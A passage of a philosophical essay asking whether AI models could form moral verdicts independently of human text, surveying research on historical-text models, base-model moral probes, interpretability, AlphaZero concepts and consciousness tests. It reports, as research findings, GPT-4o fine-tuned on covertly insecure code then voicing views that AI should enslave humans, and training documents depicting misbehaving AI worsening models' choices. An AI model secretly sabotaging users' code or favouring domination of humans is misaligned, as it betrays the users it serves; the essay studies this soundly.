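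Models in other languages also absorb the views in their training text, though the evidence is thinner. The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) learned only from text written before 1918. When the researchers gave them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a stock antisemitic figure, a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger one invented population statistics about foreign Jews. Given a neutral opening for a news item, the larger model wrote a birth notice. These few samples show that a prompt can elicit the prejudice, but not how often it would appear unprompted. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

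All this counts against a strong reading of premise 3. If the concept of goodness required a particular opinion about married women's work, Talkie and GPT-5.5 could not both have it. But it also makes the worry about the Pupil more concrete, because changing the library seems to change the verdict. If each of the ten disputed topics has a correct answer, one of the two models is wrong about each, despite having been trained on human text.

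People who talked to Talkie do not seem to have taken its "good" to be a different concept from ours, as a defender of premise 3 might claim it is. Yakura and colleagues had 240 participants predict the verdicts of either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who dealt with Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who dealt with GPT-5.5. The experiment was about nostalgia rather than meaning, but participants who thought Talkie was using "good" in a different sense would have had little reason to lower their ratings of people a century ago.

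### The same dilemma in another language

A single model can also give different verdicts on the same moral problem depending on the language of the question. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), Sualeha Farid and colleagues translated two established collections of moral problems into five languages and gave them to the same models. The verdicts often differed between languages, and the researchers traced part of the difference to the models' training text.

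Translation may explain some of this. If, as Wierzbicka argues, "right" and "wrong" are unusually English concepts, a translated question may differ slightly in meaning from the original. Models also understand some languages less well than others. But if a model had worked out from the facts of a case that an act was wrong, the language of the question should make little difference, just as it makes no difference to whether 91 is prime. Large differences between languages suggest that a model is drawing on what writers in each language tend to say.

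### Adding and removing text

Training texts from different periods or in different languages differ in thousands of ways at once. Other experimenters have varied one kind of content and kept the rest the same.

Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), trained small models on ordinary web pages mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text by default. They also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made them easier to steer away from it afterwards. Learning to recognise abuse was therefore partly separate from tending to avoid it, and some exposure to abusive text helped the models recognise it.

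In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues added invented documents about AI systems to the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models made worse choices when the documents showed AI systems behaving badly, while documents about AI systems behaving well cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. A model can evidently learn how to behave from descriptions of behavior, without anyone rewarding it for a particular answer.

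Neither study removed moral language, and no well-known experiment seems to have done so. *a testable approach to ai value alignment* proposes one that would check whether more intelligent systems converge on the same ethical conclusions even when their training data contain no moral information.

The proposal is hard to carry out because a model could learn a great deal of human morality without seeing a moral word. Deleting every sentence that contains "cruel", "wrong" or "ought" would still leave novels in which the neighbours stop speaking to a man who beats his dog, and court reports in which a judge sends him to prison. A stricter filter would have to remove praise, blame, punishment, apology and most fiction, which might leave only material such as chemistry, weather records and the fracture rates of hens.

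A model trained on the filtered text would resemble the Surveyor, and nobody could ask it whether cages are cruel without first teaching it the word "cruel". The experimenters would presumably teach the word with examples of cruel acts, which would bring back some of the opinions that the filter had removed. They might do better to attempt to build the Deriver, by teaching the model only a general word such as "ought", through the word's connection with planning and choice, and then seeing what it concluded about particular cases.

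### Knowing what a moral person would do

A language model can absorb an opinion by learning that people think something is wrong, or by coming to favour that view in its own output. Base models are good for studying the difference because they have learned only to predict text, and nobody has yet trained them to behave like an assistant.

*Are base models aligned by default?* describes an experiment on five base models from the Chinese Qwen3 family. The experimenter wrote 28 scenarios in which a user asks for something dubious, such as a fake email from a bank, and had each model continue the phrase "I would choose to". The phrase began with "As a moral person" in some runs, "As an immoral person" in others, and neither in the rest. The experimenter compared the probability of pro-social verbs, such as "refuse" and "decline", with that of verbs such as "write" and "help". In the table, a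 share of 1 means that all the probability on the listed verbs went to the pro-social ones.

| Parameters | Difference in pro-social share between "moral" and "immoral" openings | Pro-social share with neither opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 14 billion | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The model with 1.7 billion parameters distinguished a moral person's choices from an immoral person's fairly well, but by default it leaned slightly towards helping with the fraud. Larger models drew the distinction more sharply and also tended to side with the moral person. In this family, the ability to draw the distinction therefore seems to appear at a smaller model size than the preference for the moral person's choices. The evidence for this order is weak, because with so few scenarios the 95% confidence interval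 for the figure of 0.37 runs from 0.24 to 0.51.

Even the largest model would continue as the immoral person when the prompt called for it, because it had learned both characters. Its default was also less firm than one might infer from 0.76, since the listed verbs together received only about 15% of the total probability. Progress also varied by scenario. The models learned early to decline to invent academic citations, but the largest still leaned towards giving medical advice while posing as a licensed doctor.

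The default may also have another explanation, which is that the larger base models learned how AI assistants behave as well as what human writers consider moral. Each scenario starts with a user asking "me" for something, as chatbot users do, and the internet now contains many examples of chatbots refusing such requests. Qwen's developers also used earlier Qwen models to generate some of Qwen3's training text, according to their technical report.

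The openings pose another problem for someone asking about the hens. When they ask a base model what a moral person would say about cages, they are asking what people expect a moral person to say. An accurate answer would tell them about human opinion, which they already know.

### One evaluation or many

Willemsen and Reuter found that most English speakers think it contradictory to call something cruel while denying that this is negative. A language model could reproduce that link through one general capacity to evaluate, which it applies to cruelty, rudeness and recklessness, or through a separate habit for each word. The difference matters because the Deriver needs the general capacity without the specific judgments.

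*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines the internals of 14 models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or two, with one version better than the other. The moral pairs contrasted acts such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Other pairs differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and a last group did not concern anyone's conduct. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing their purpose, and the researchers kept 227 pairs.

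They then studied the models' attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran a model on one phrase, copied one head's output into its run on the other phrase, and measured how much the verdict changed. They focused on the ten heads in each model that an earlier search had identified as moral. These heads contributed about the same share to verdicts about rude remarks or risky shortcuts as to moral verdicts, whereas specifically moral heads should have contributed less to the nonmoral ones. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the phrases ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when they ended in a plain "is".

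Switching off these ten heads removed a fifth to a quarter of a model's preference for the better version of a pair. The researchers also tried 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a standard collection of moral test cases written by other people. Switching them off removed 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in that set, while switching off ten random heads removed 1–3%.

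So these models seem to use much the same machinery to evaluate things, whatever the standard. The heads played a similar part even when something good or bad happened to a person and nobody was to blame. The models do keep track of which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models agreed with the annotators 81–92% of the time. But removing that information weakened the moral preference by only 2–11% in seven of the eight models where this was tested.

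The study also gives a reason to be careful with claims about moral knowledge inside models. Researchers often search for "features", recurring patterns in a model's activity, that respond to moral text. Most of the features that Liga and colleagues found this way responded mainly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt, and much less to what the phrase was about.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reaches a compatible result by a different method. It reports that the directions models use for different moral concerns partly overlap, with a similarity of 0.26 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The figure was 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The results from Liga and colleagues suggest that some of this overlap could reflect evaluation in general rather than anything specifically moral.

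This is mildly encouraging for the Deriver, since something like a thin evaluation exists in these models and covers many kinds of case. But the models learned it from text about thousands of specific cases, and nobody has shown that it would work without them. The shared machinery also doesn't determine which opinions occur together, since the same heads could presumably produce approval of spanking in one model and disapproval in another.

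Other experiments train a model to change one kind of behaviour and look for changes elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code. About 20% of the time, it gave dangerous advice or expressed views such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not do this. When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared.

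The code was the same in both versions, so the difference must lie in what the code implied about its author. In the model, secretly harming a customer seems to be connected with wanting to dominate humanity. A general notion of badness would explain this connection. So would a stock character, because in human stories someone who sabotages his customers is usually a villain in other ways too. If the second explanation is right, the connection comes from the conventions of fiction and gossip and need not reflect anything about the concept of badness. The connection is also loose, since most of the model's answers remained normal.

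Attempts to train good behaviour that carries over to new situations have had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training the models directly on cases like those in the test improved their test scores but did not help in separate audits. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

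If thick and thin evaluation were inseparable, teaching a model that some acts are wrong should reliably change how it treats other acts. It sometimes does, as when Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, but not always. The results from Kutasov and colleagues could be read as showing that examples with reasons generalize further than examples with only the right answer. That would fit the idea that a learner needs to grasp what the cases have in common, though the experiments measured the models' behavior, not their understanding.

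### The mining company and the Veth

Some people think language models already reach moral conclusions by reasoning alone. A LessWrong post, *evidence of value convergence without rlhf*, describes an attempt to show this. The author chose the base version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters because it had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later stage of training in which human ratings shape a model's answers.

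In the prompt, the model is the director of a mining company on another planet, and its only mandate is to maximise output and profit. The planet is home to the Veth, who form lasting bonds, show distress when those bonds break, solve problems and avoid harm. The company could capture them and use them as unpaid labour. This would cut costs by 40% and triple output, no law forbids it, and nobody outside the company would ever know. The model must reason from first principles, without appealing to existing moral rules.

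In 49 coherent trials, the model recommended against the plan 82% of the time. When the prompt added that the director would be shut down for failing to adopt the most profitable policy, the model recommended against the plan in 65% of 26 coherent trials. The author suggests that the results challenge the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal.

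The experiment has several weaknesses, most of which the author admits. It used one small model and one story, and the author alone classified the answers. With so few trials, the drop from 82% to 65% could be chance. The prompt also steers the model, because questions about whether the Veth have interests and how the plan would affect them come before the request for a decision. Some of the objections were about business rather than morality, including one about "long-term strategic risks" to the company.

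Fixing all of this would still leave the main problem. Humans have written an enormous amount about slavery, and most recent writing condemns it. Science fiction also has similar stories, such as the film *Avatar* (2009), in which a mining company tries to drive an alien people off their land. A model that had merely absorbed what humans say about such things would recommend against capturing the Veth, and so would a model that had worked out for itself that capturing them was wrong, so even ten thousand trials would not distinguish the two explanations.

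Telling the model to ignore moral rules does not help, because an instruction cannot remove what the model has learned. In one answer about the Veth, the model wrote that their complexity "warrants ethical treatment" despite the instruction. Similarly, according to Yakura and colleagues, telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date does not reliably keep later knowledge out. Choosing a base model doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes only the opinions that human raters add at the end of training and leaves those in the books and web pages the model learned from first. With Qwen3, even some of the raters' opinions may remain, because its training data includes text from earlier Qwen models.

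Another post in favour of the same idea, *convergence of human and ai values*, concedes that apparent ethical reasoning in current models is very weak evidence, because the values could have come from the training data.

A model trained on historical texts might provide a better test. Suppose most of those texts defended forced labour, and the model still advised against capturing the Veth. It might have taken this view from a minority of its sources, since there were abolitionists wherever there was much debate about slavery, and a sceptic would want to know why the model sided with them. If it did so because their arguments were better, its verdict would be worth something even though every argument came from a human.

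### Why agreement scores miss independence

Most researchers who test the moral abilities of language models are not looking for independence from humans, and their usual method could not detect it. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers on the subject from 2020 to 2025. In 52 of them, researchers scored models by comparing the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as online workers' answers or expert opinion.

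Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the human reference answers are wrong on 50 of them. A perfect copy of human opinion scores 100%. A reasoner that gets every question right scores 95%, losing marks on the 50 questions where people could have learned from it. A third system that copies human opinion but garbles 50 answers at random also scores 95%. The score therefore ranks the copy above the reasoner that is always right, and doesn't distinguish that reasoner from the garbled copy.

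Snoswell and colleagues object to such scoring for a different reason. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral questions, so researchers have no ground truth to compare a model with except in extreme cases. Different ways of combining people's judgments also give different results, and the combined judgments can be inconsistent even if each person's are consistent. They would prefer to ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range and are consistent across similar cases, whether the model can justify them, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

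These are sensible things to want in an adviser, but only some bear on independence. Humans decide what falls within the acceptable range, so a model that discovered a widespread moral error might fail that test, as an early opponent of slavery would have in many places. Consistency is useful because researchers can measure it without knowing the right answers, and 28 of the 69 papers did so. But a model could be perfectly consistent just by copying the opinions of consistent people.

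Justification looks more promising. In Barnett's example, Chad's agreement with Beth was evidence because he had checked her answer. To find out whether a model does anything similar, researchers need to know whether the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its verdict. A model could copy its view of the cages and then write an excellent argument for it. Researchers asked models for justifications in 33 of the papers, but Snoswell and colleagues found none that investigated whether the justifications grounded the verdicts.

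Nearly all the test cases also make the task easier by presenting a short description in which someone has already picked out the facts that matter. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the job for the model, and they identified only one paper in which a model had to find the morally relevant details in raw information. A question about a farmer whose hens cannot spread their wings, for example, already includes the relevant fact. A test using raw information might instead give the model a year of farm records, with feed deliveries, egg counts, vet bills and temperatures, and check whether it mentioned the cages at all.

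## Systems that form their own concepts, and attempts to translate them

The Deriver shares one very general concept with humans and works out the rest alone. Another way around the dilemma would be for a reasoner to form all its concepts without human help, and for people to then work out how those concepts relate to their own. Bridging and integration are two proposals for doing this with a word like the Stranger's "glim". Researchers have tried versions of both on real AI systems, though not in ethics.

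### Chess concepts that nobody taught

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. It had the rules and the result of each game, but it never saw a human game and was not rewarded for playing like a human. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that it learned many human chess concepts, which could be accurately predicted from the activity of its neural network.

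Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that humans did not already have. AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In any position, the search yields a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers assumed that a concept lay behind the preference, and that the concept corresponded to a direction, v, in the network's activity. If z⁺ is the activity at some step of the preferred line and z⁻ is the activity at the same step of a rejected line, then v has to satisfy

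v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. In other words, the preferred line always scores at least as high on the concept as the rejected one. For something that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Among the directions that fit, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set irrelevant entries to zero. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them might have been arbitrary.

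To find complex concepts, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidate concepts twice, first by whether each could be taught. To test this, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

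The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's positions than on the human ones. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived. Because this filter only compares games, a surviving concept might be one that some humans understand but rarely use.

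### What four grandmasters learned

Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first looked for the best move in positions illustrating three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's chosen moves and planned continuations for the same positions. Finally, they tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. The researchers taught only by example. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), explains that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

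The four players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. These percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean that together they improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's line first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The benefit appears several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop but still stands better because the pawn move has weakened the defences around Black's king. The grandmaster had missed all four of the first puzzles for this concept, but solved two of the four new ones.

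The study had only four players, and all of them were taught, so there is no untaught group to compare them with. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones, and the players may have picked up a general feel for AlphaZero's style rather than the particular concepts. With another concept, one player found AlphaZero's move before the teaching and missed it afterwards. Still, the results suggest that people can learn at least part of a concept that a machine formed without them.

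### Shared rules and a way to win

The grandmasters had an advantage over anyone dealing with the Stranger, because they already understood AlphaZero's verdicts, while nobody understands the Stranger's. "Move the queen to c1" describes the same move whether a program or a person chooses it, since both play on the same board by the same rules. The grandmasters only had to learn the concept behind the move.

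In chess, humans and AlphaZero also share a goal. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Because AlphaZero plays better than any human, matching its move is good evidence of having found a strong one. The shared goal probably also explains why AlphaZero rediscovered many human concepts.

Suppose researchers used the same method on the Stranger. They would compare the plans it chose with those it rejected, find a direction in its activity that separated them, and show people the clearest examples. With practice, people might predict quite accurately which cages the Stranger would call glim. But they would have no equivalent of a won game to show that the Stranger was right to object to those cages.

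Designers could try to supply a moral equivalent of winning, for example by rewarding a population of artificial agents according to how many desires were satisfied overall. The agents might then develop concepts that no human had thought of. But the designers would have to decide whose desires counted. The agents would probably treat small cages as seriously bad if the score included hens, and would probably ignore the cages if it didn't. Even if the agents' concepts were new, their verdict on the cages would largely depend on the designers' choice.

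### A new word for a machine's "good"

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should stop describing machine concepts in ordinary words, because familiar labels encourage wishful thinking. Researchers who find something in a model that responds to positive and negative reviews may call it "sentiment" and assume that it matches the human concept. A new word would remind them that it might not. People could also combine the new word with ordinary language, for instance by asking for answers that are good in the machine's sense, but short.

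One objection is that people can already describe any new concept in existing words. Hewitt and his co-authors accept that this may be possible, but compare it to having to talk about houses without the word "house". The comparison is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it does little to resolve the dilemma. If a long description captures the machine's concept, people could have understood it without the new word, and if no description does, the word only labels something they have yet to learn.

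As a demonstration, the researchers had Gemma, a small Google model, write and score several answers to each of many requests. They then added a word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers representing that word, until asking for an answer with the quality the word stood for made Gemma favour the kind of answer it had scored highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. On average, Gemma scored the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2.

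Most people would expect a bad tiramisu recipe to contain too much salt, so the new word exposed a difference between Gemma's standard and ours. However, that standard was for the quality of answers rather than moral goodness. Gemma had also learned from human text, so its concept of "good" is more like a variant of ours than a foreign concept.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method on seven simple concepts chosen by humans, including flattery, brevity and deliberately wrong answers. On average, the new words moved a newer Gemma model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers also asked the model what each word meant, then used its explanation in place of the word, which moved the model 83% of the way on average. But for a word that made the model say "like"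 very often, the explanation moved it only 32% of the way, while the word itself moved it 103%. A model can therefore respond to a concept much better than it can explain it.

In the same study, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers, and it suggested "lack". People don't use "lack" to mean "brief", but asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, the median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. This may only be a quirky reaction to an odd request. But if it reflects a difference in meaning, the difference would be harder to notice than a word like "glim", because people would think they already understood "lack".

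### Translating without a dictionary

Gemma could already read English when the researchers gave it new words. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask under what conditions anyone could translate a language with no bilingual speakers and no translated texts. Their main example is the communication of sperm whales.

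The method relies on wrong translations usually sounding implausible. For instance, a calf is much more likely to nurse from its mother than from its father, so a translator that keeps producing sentences about calves nursing from their fathers is probably mistaken. A computer tries many translators on the same recordings and chooses the one whose output is most plausible overall. A prior, which a language model could supply, measures plausibility by assigning a probability to each English sentence.

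The researchers illustrate this with a few Welsh sentences about what sea animals eat. One Welsh word appears in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Another appears twice in a single sentence. In the matching English facts, only sharks eat their own kind, so that word probably means "shark". A reader can identify the remaining words from which animal eats which.

In a simplified model where each language describes a network of such relations, the chosen translator's error rate is very probably no more than a constant times

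log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of things English can name, r is the number the foreign language can name, d is the average number of relations per thing, and m is the number of foreign sentences. The common ground, α, runs from 0, where the two networks are unrelated, to 1, where they agree completely. Collecting more sentences shrinks the second term but not the first. Halving the common ground quadruples the first term, while doubling the number of relations halves it. Translating a richer language therefore requires less common ground, but the formula provides no guarantee when α is 0.

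The theory also assumes that the correct translator is among the candidates and that its output has nonzero probability under the prior. These assumptions are reasonable for statements about sharks, because sharks eat the same things whatever language describes them. For moral statements, someone has to decide which opinions count as plausible.

A prior based on human writing would give "starving prisoners is cruel" a much higher probability than "starving prisoners is kind". It would therefore favour translators that made the Stranger agree with humans, much as Davidson's interpreter does. The prior would also affect verdicts about hens. Suppose two translators fit all the other evidence equally well, but one turns the Stranger's statement into "small cages are cruel" and the other into "small cages are not cruel". If the prior gives the first sentence twice the probability of the second,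 the method will choose the first translator, whatever the Stranger meant. The supposed verdict would then be human opinion, and its likelihood ratio would be 1.

If researchers removed all moral opinion from the prior, they would have to rely on other patterns. If speakers try to prevent glim acts and punish those who commit them, for example, that would suggest that "glim" expresses condemnation. But this would not distinguish between two concepts that are used in the same way to condemn different acts, as Eklund's conflicting alternatives are. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a similar possibility, in which two beings converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. A better prior might include moral opinions about prisoners but none about hens, which would help researchers translate "glim" without deciding the case that people want to ask about.

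### Matching two models' representations

Translation without paired examples already works between some AI models. A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models usually give the same passage completely different lists. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a network to convert one model's lists into another's without showing it two lists for the same passage.

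They gave the network a million embeddings from each model, made from separate sets of passages. They trained a second network to distinguish converted embeddings from genuine ones, and trained the first to produce conversions that the second would misclassify as genuine. They also required that converting an embedding to the other model and back return roughly the original, and that passages with similar embeddings still have similar embeddings after conversion. Because this kind of training is unstable, they kept the best of several attempts.

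To test the result, they converted an embedding and looked for its true counterpart among 8,192 candidates. With five text models, the closest candidate was the right one 82–100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. With medical records, which differed greatly from the training passages, the figure ranged from 1% to 100%. It ranged from 0% to 72% when one of the models was CLIP, which had learned partly from images.

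Jha and colleagues conclude that models trained for the same purpose on the same kind of data develop structures similar enough to translate between without examples. Their text models already had much in common because all had learned from human writing, and the researchers knew that the hidden passages were in English. The weaker results with CLIP suggest that the method becomes less reliable as models' training diverges. A reasoner that had formed its concepts alone would differ from a text model far more than CLIP does.

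Even a perfect match would show only which passage in one model corresponds to which in the other. Talkie, a model trained on pre-1931 text, and a modern model might both represent spanking as close to discipline and childhood but disagree about whether it is justifiable.

### Keeping a machine away from human talk

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner faced a similar problem about consciousness, and described a test for it in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?* A chatbot that talks about its feelings may only be repeating what humans say about theirs. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes models that, when asked how they write, claim to read a passage aloud to check its flow.

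In Schneider and Turner's AI Consciousness Test, developers keep a system off the internet and prevent it from learning much about consciousness or neuroscience. They then ask it, for example, whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. In *Artificial You*, Schneider also suggests asking whether it understands reincarnation. Even people who don't believe in reincarnation can roughly imagine their minds returning, and Schneider thinks such ideas come easily to us because we know consciousness from the inside. If an isolated system grasped them too, the best explanation would be that it was conscious. Failing the test wouldn't show that a system lacks consciousness, since human infants would also fail.

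Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, point out that the system has to understand words in the questions, such as "survive", and may need others, such as "sad", to express a reaction. With too few words it cannot take the test, but with too many it might work out what the questioners expect. Udell and Schwitzgebel assume for the sake of argument that developers could find an "epistemic sweet spot" between the two. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) questions this assumption, because a system may be unable to develop a rich enough vocabulary without the philosophy, science and literature that discuss consciousness.

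Udell and Schwitzgebel's main objection is that the test has an "audience problem". People who want such a test worry that a machine could talk convincingly about consciousness without being conscious. If a machine passes, its answers will also have a mechanical explanation, perhaps that it associated deletion with death and death with sadness. The worried people have no reason to think this process involves consciousness, so they should still be worried, and everyone else was willing to believe the machine without the test. Bishop (2018), in the commentary *Is Anyone Home?*, doubts that computation can produce consciousness at all, and presumably no answer would persuade a reader who shares that view. Udell and Schwitzgebel still think the test could be useful if researchers also examined how the machine produced its answers.

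A stricter approach is to see whether machines invent the relevant ideas. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes small virtual worlds whose inhabitants start with no language, no concept of self and almost no exposure to human text. It builds on the philosopher Todd Moody's argument that a civilisation of zombies, imaginary beings that act like humans but have no experiences, would never come up with the concept of consciousness, because the concept would have nothing to refer to.

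### A moral version of the test

Developers could similarly keep a system away from human moral talk and see whether it grasped or invented moral ideas. To test its grasp, they might describe an agent that can gain by secretly harming another, and ask the system whether anything besides the risk of being caught counts against doing so. They might look for invention by letting many systems trade and compete, and checking whether the systems came to use a word to object to harmful acts even when they would benefit from those acts. A system that accepted the same objection to its own conduct would have a concept quite close to "ought not".

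The audience problem would return, since the systems might condemn cheating only because condemning it is advantageous. Anyone who suspects that human morality arose that way would suspect the same of theirs. It would also be hard to rule out the designers' influence. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* treats whatever structures appear in its virtual worlds as emergent rather than inherited from human language, but those structures could still reflect the tasks that humans chose.

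The moral test would be easier in one respect. Schneider and Turner want to learn about the machine itself, but someone who asks it about cages wants to learn about cages, so the machine would not have to be conscious or care about the answer. Similarly, a human could tell the pebble-sorters that a heap of 1,957 was incorrect without caring about heap sizes.

### Where the vocabulary starts to carry opinions

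An isolated system would need to learn some words before anyone could ask it about hens. The table shows one order in which a teacher might introduce those words.

| Words | How the teacher explains them | Moral opinion passed on |
|---|---|---|
| "Hen", "cage", "fracture" | By showing examples | None |
| "Want", "plan", "better for getting eggs" | By referring to goals and ways of reaching them | None |
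| "Ought, all things considered" | By linking the judgment to what the system intends to do | None about particular acts |
| "Morally ought" | By saying that others' interests matter as well as the agent's own | Someone else counts |
| "Cruel", by definition | As what people morally ought not to do because of the suffering it causes and their attitude to that suffering | Suffering can count against an act |
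| "Cruel", by example | By pointing to beaten dogs and starved prisoners | Verdicts on those cases, and perhaps on which similarities matter |

The first clearly moral opinion comes with "morally ought". Before that, the system can ask what to do, but it may take this as a question about its own goals. To explain the moral question, the teacher has to mention the interests of others, and the wording could decide whether hens count. They do if "others" means anything that can suffer, but not if it means only people. The teacher could leave "others" undefined and let the system decide whom to include. That would still rule out the view that only one's own interests matter, but it would leave open whether hens count.

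Examples are riskier, because the teacher also has to correct mistakes. A correction passes on a moral opinion if it rejects an answer that someone who fully understood the word could have given. If the system calls a brick wall cruel, the teacher can correct it without taking a moral position, but if it says the cages are not cruel, any correction would pass on a moral opinion. Starving a prisoner is a harder case, because philosophers who disagree about moral fixed points would also disagree about whether a system that approved of it had misunderstood "cruel".

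The right amount of teaching also depends on what people want to ask. An example about a beaten dog would do no harm if the question were about prisoners, but if it were about hens, the example would give the system part of the answer, that animals can be victims of cruelty. Leaving animals out may not solve the problem, because a system that had seen only human victims might conclude that only humans can be victims of cruelty.

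Developers could measure this effect by teaching the word to several copies of the system with different examples. One copy might see only human victims, another might also see dogs, and a third might learn only the definition. If the copies disagreed about the cages, the teaching would probably be the cause. If they agreed, their verdict would be less likely to have come from the teacher's choice of examples, though it could still depend on something all the lessons shared.

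## Whether an independent verdict could be trusted without checking it against human morality

Suppose several isolated systems each learned the word "cruel" from different examples, and all report that keeping hens in small cages is not cruel. People understand the verdict, and the systems did not copy it from them. The systems may have noticed something humans have missed, or they may be bad at judging cruelty. People need some reason to think the systems are reliable before they change their minds about the cages.

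### Forecasters and cobblers

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the philosopher Sarah McGrath says that moral advice has no check as simple as going outside to test a weather forecast. Customers can tell which cobbler is good by wearing the shoes, even if they know nothing about shoemaking. But to decide whether Peter Singer, a utilitarian, is a better moral guide than Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, people have to use their own moral judgment.

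McGrath does not object in principle to consulting experts on moral questions. If moral questions have correct answers, some people may be better than others at finding them. Yet it sounds odd for a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat to give it up only because his wife tells him it is wrong, while it would not sound odd for him to turn left because she has a better sense of direction. *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents such differences as a puzzle for realists.

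Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, reports a second reason McGrath gives for doubting that we can identify moral experts. Philosophers have examined moral questions at length without agreeing. If they had all converged on one theory, outsiders might have taken that as a sign of expertise.

McGrath thinks morality differs from weather forecasting only in degree, because people get some feedback on moral questions. Social unrest, for example, is evidence that a society is unjust. This feedback is weakest when the victims, such as hens, cannot protest effectively.

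She also describes a way to build a track record. If you often disagree with a friend but usually come to accept the friend's view after further thought, you have some reason to trust that friend on questions where you still disagree. People could keep a similar record for a machine, but they might come to agree with it because it is persuasive rather than right. The evidence would be stronger if people who had never heard the machine's arguments later reached the same conclusions.

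### Too little common ground

In *Reflection and disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga argues that when you disagree with someone, how far you should defer to them depends on how likely you thought they were to be right if you disagreed, before you worked through the question yourself. Suppose two friends think they are equally good at judging horse races. One is sure that Horse A won, and the other is sure that Horse B did. Elga thinks each should be only 50% confident of being right. If each could favour her own judgment, for example by 70% to 30%, then after many such disagreements she could conclude that she was the better judge without ever learning who had won a race.

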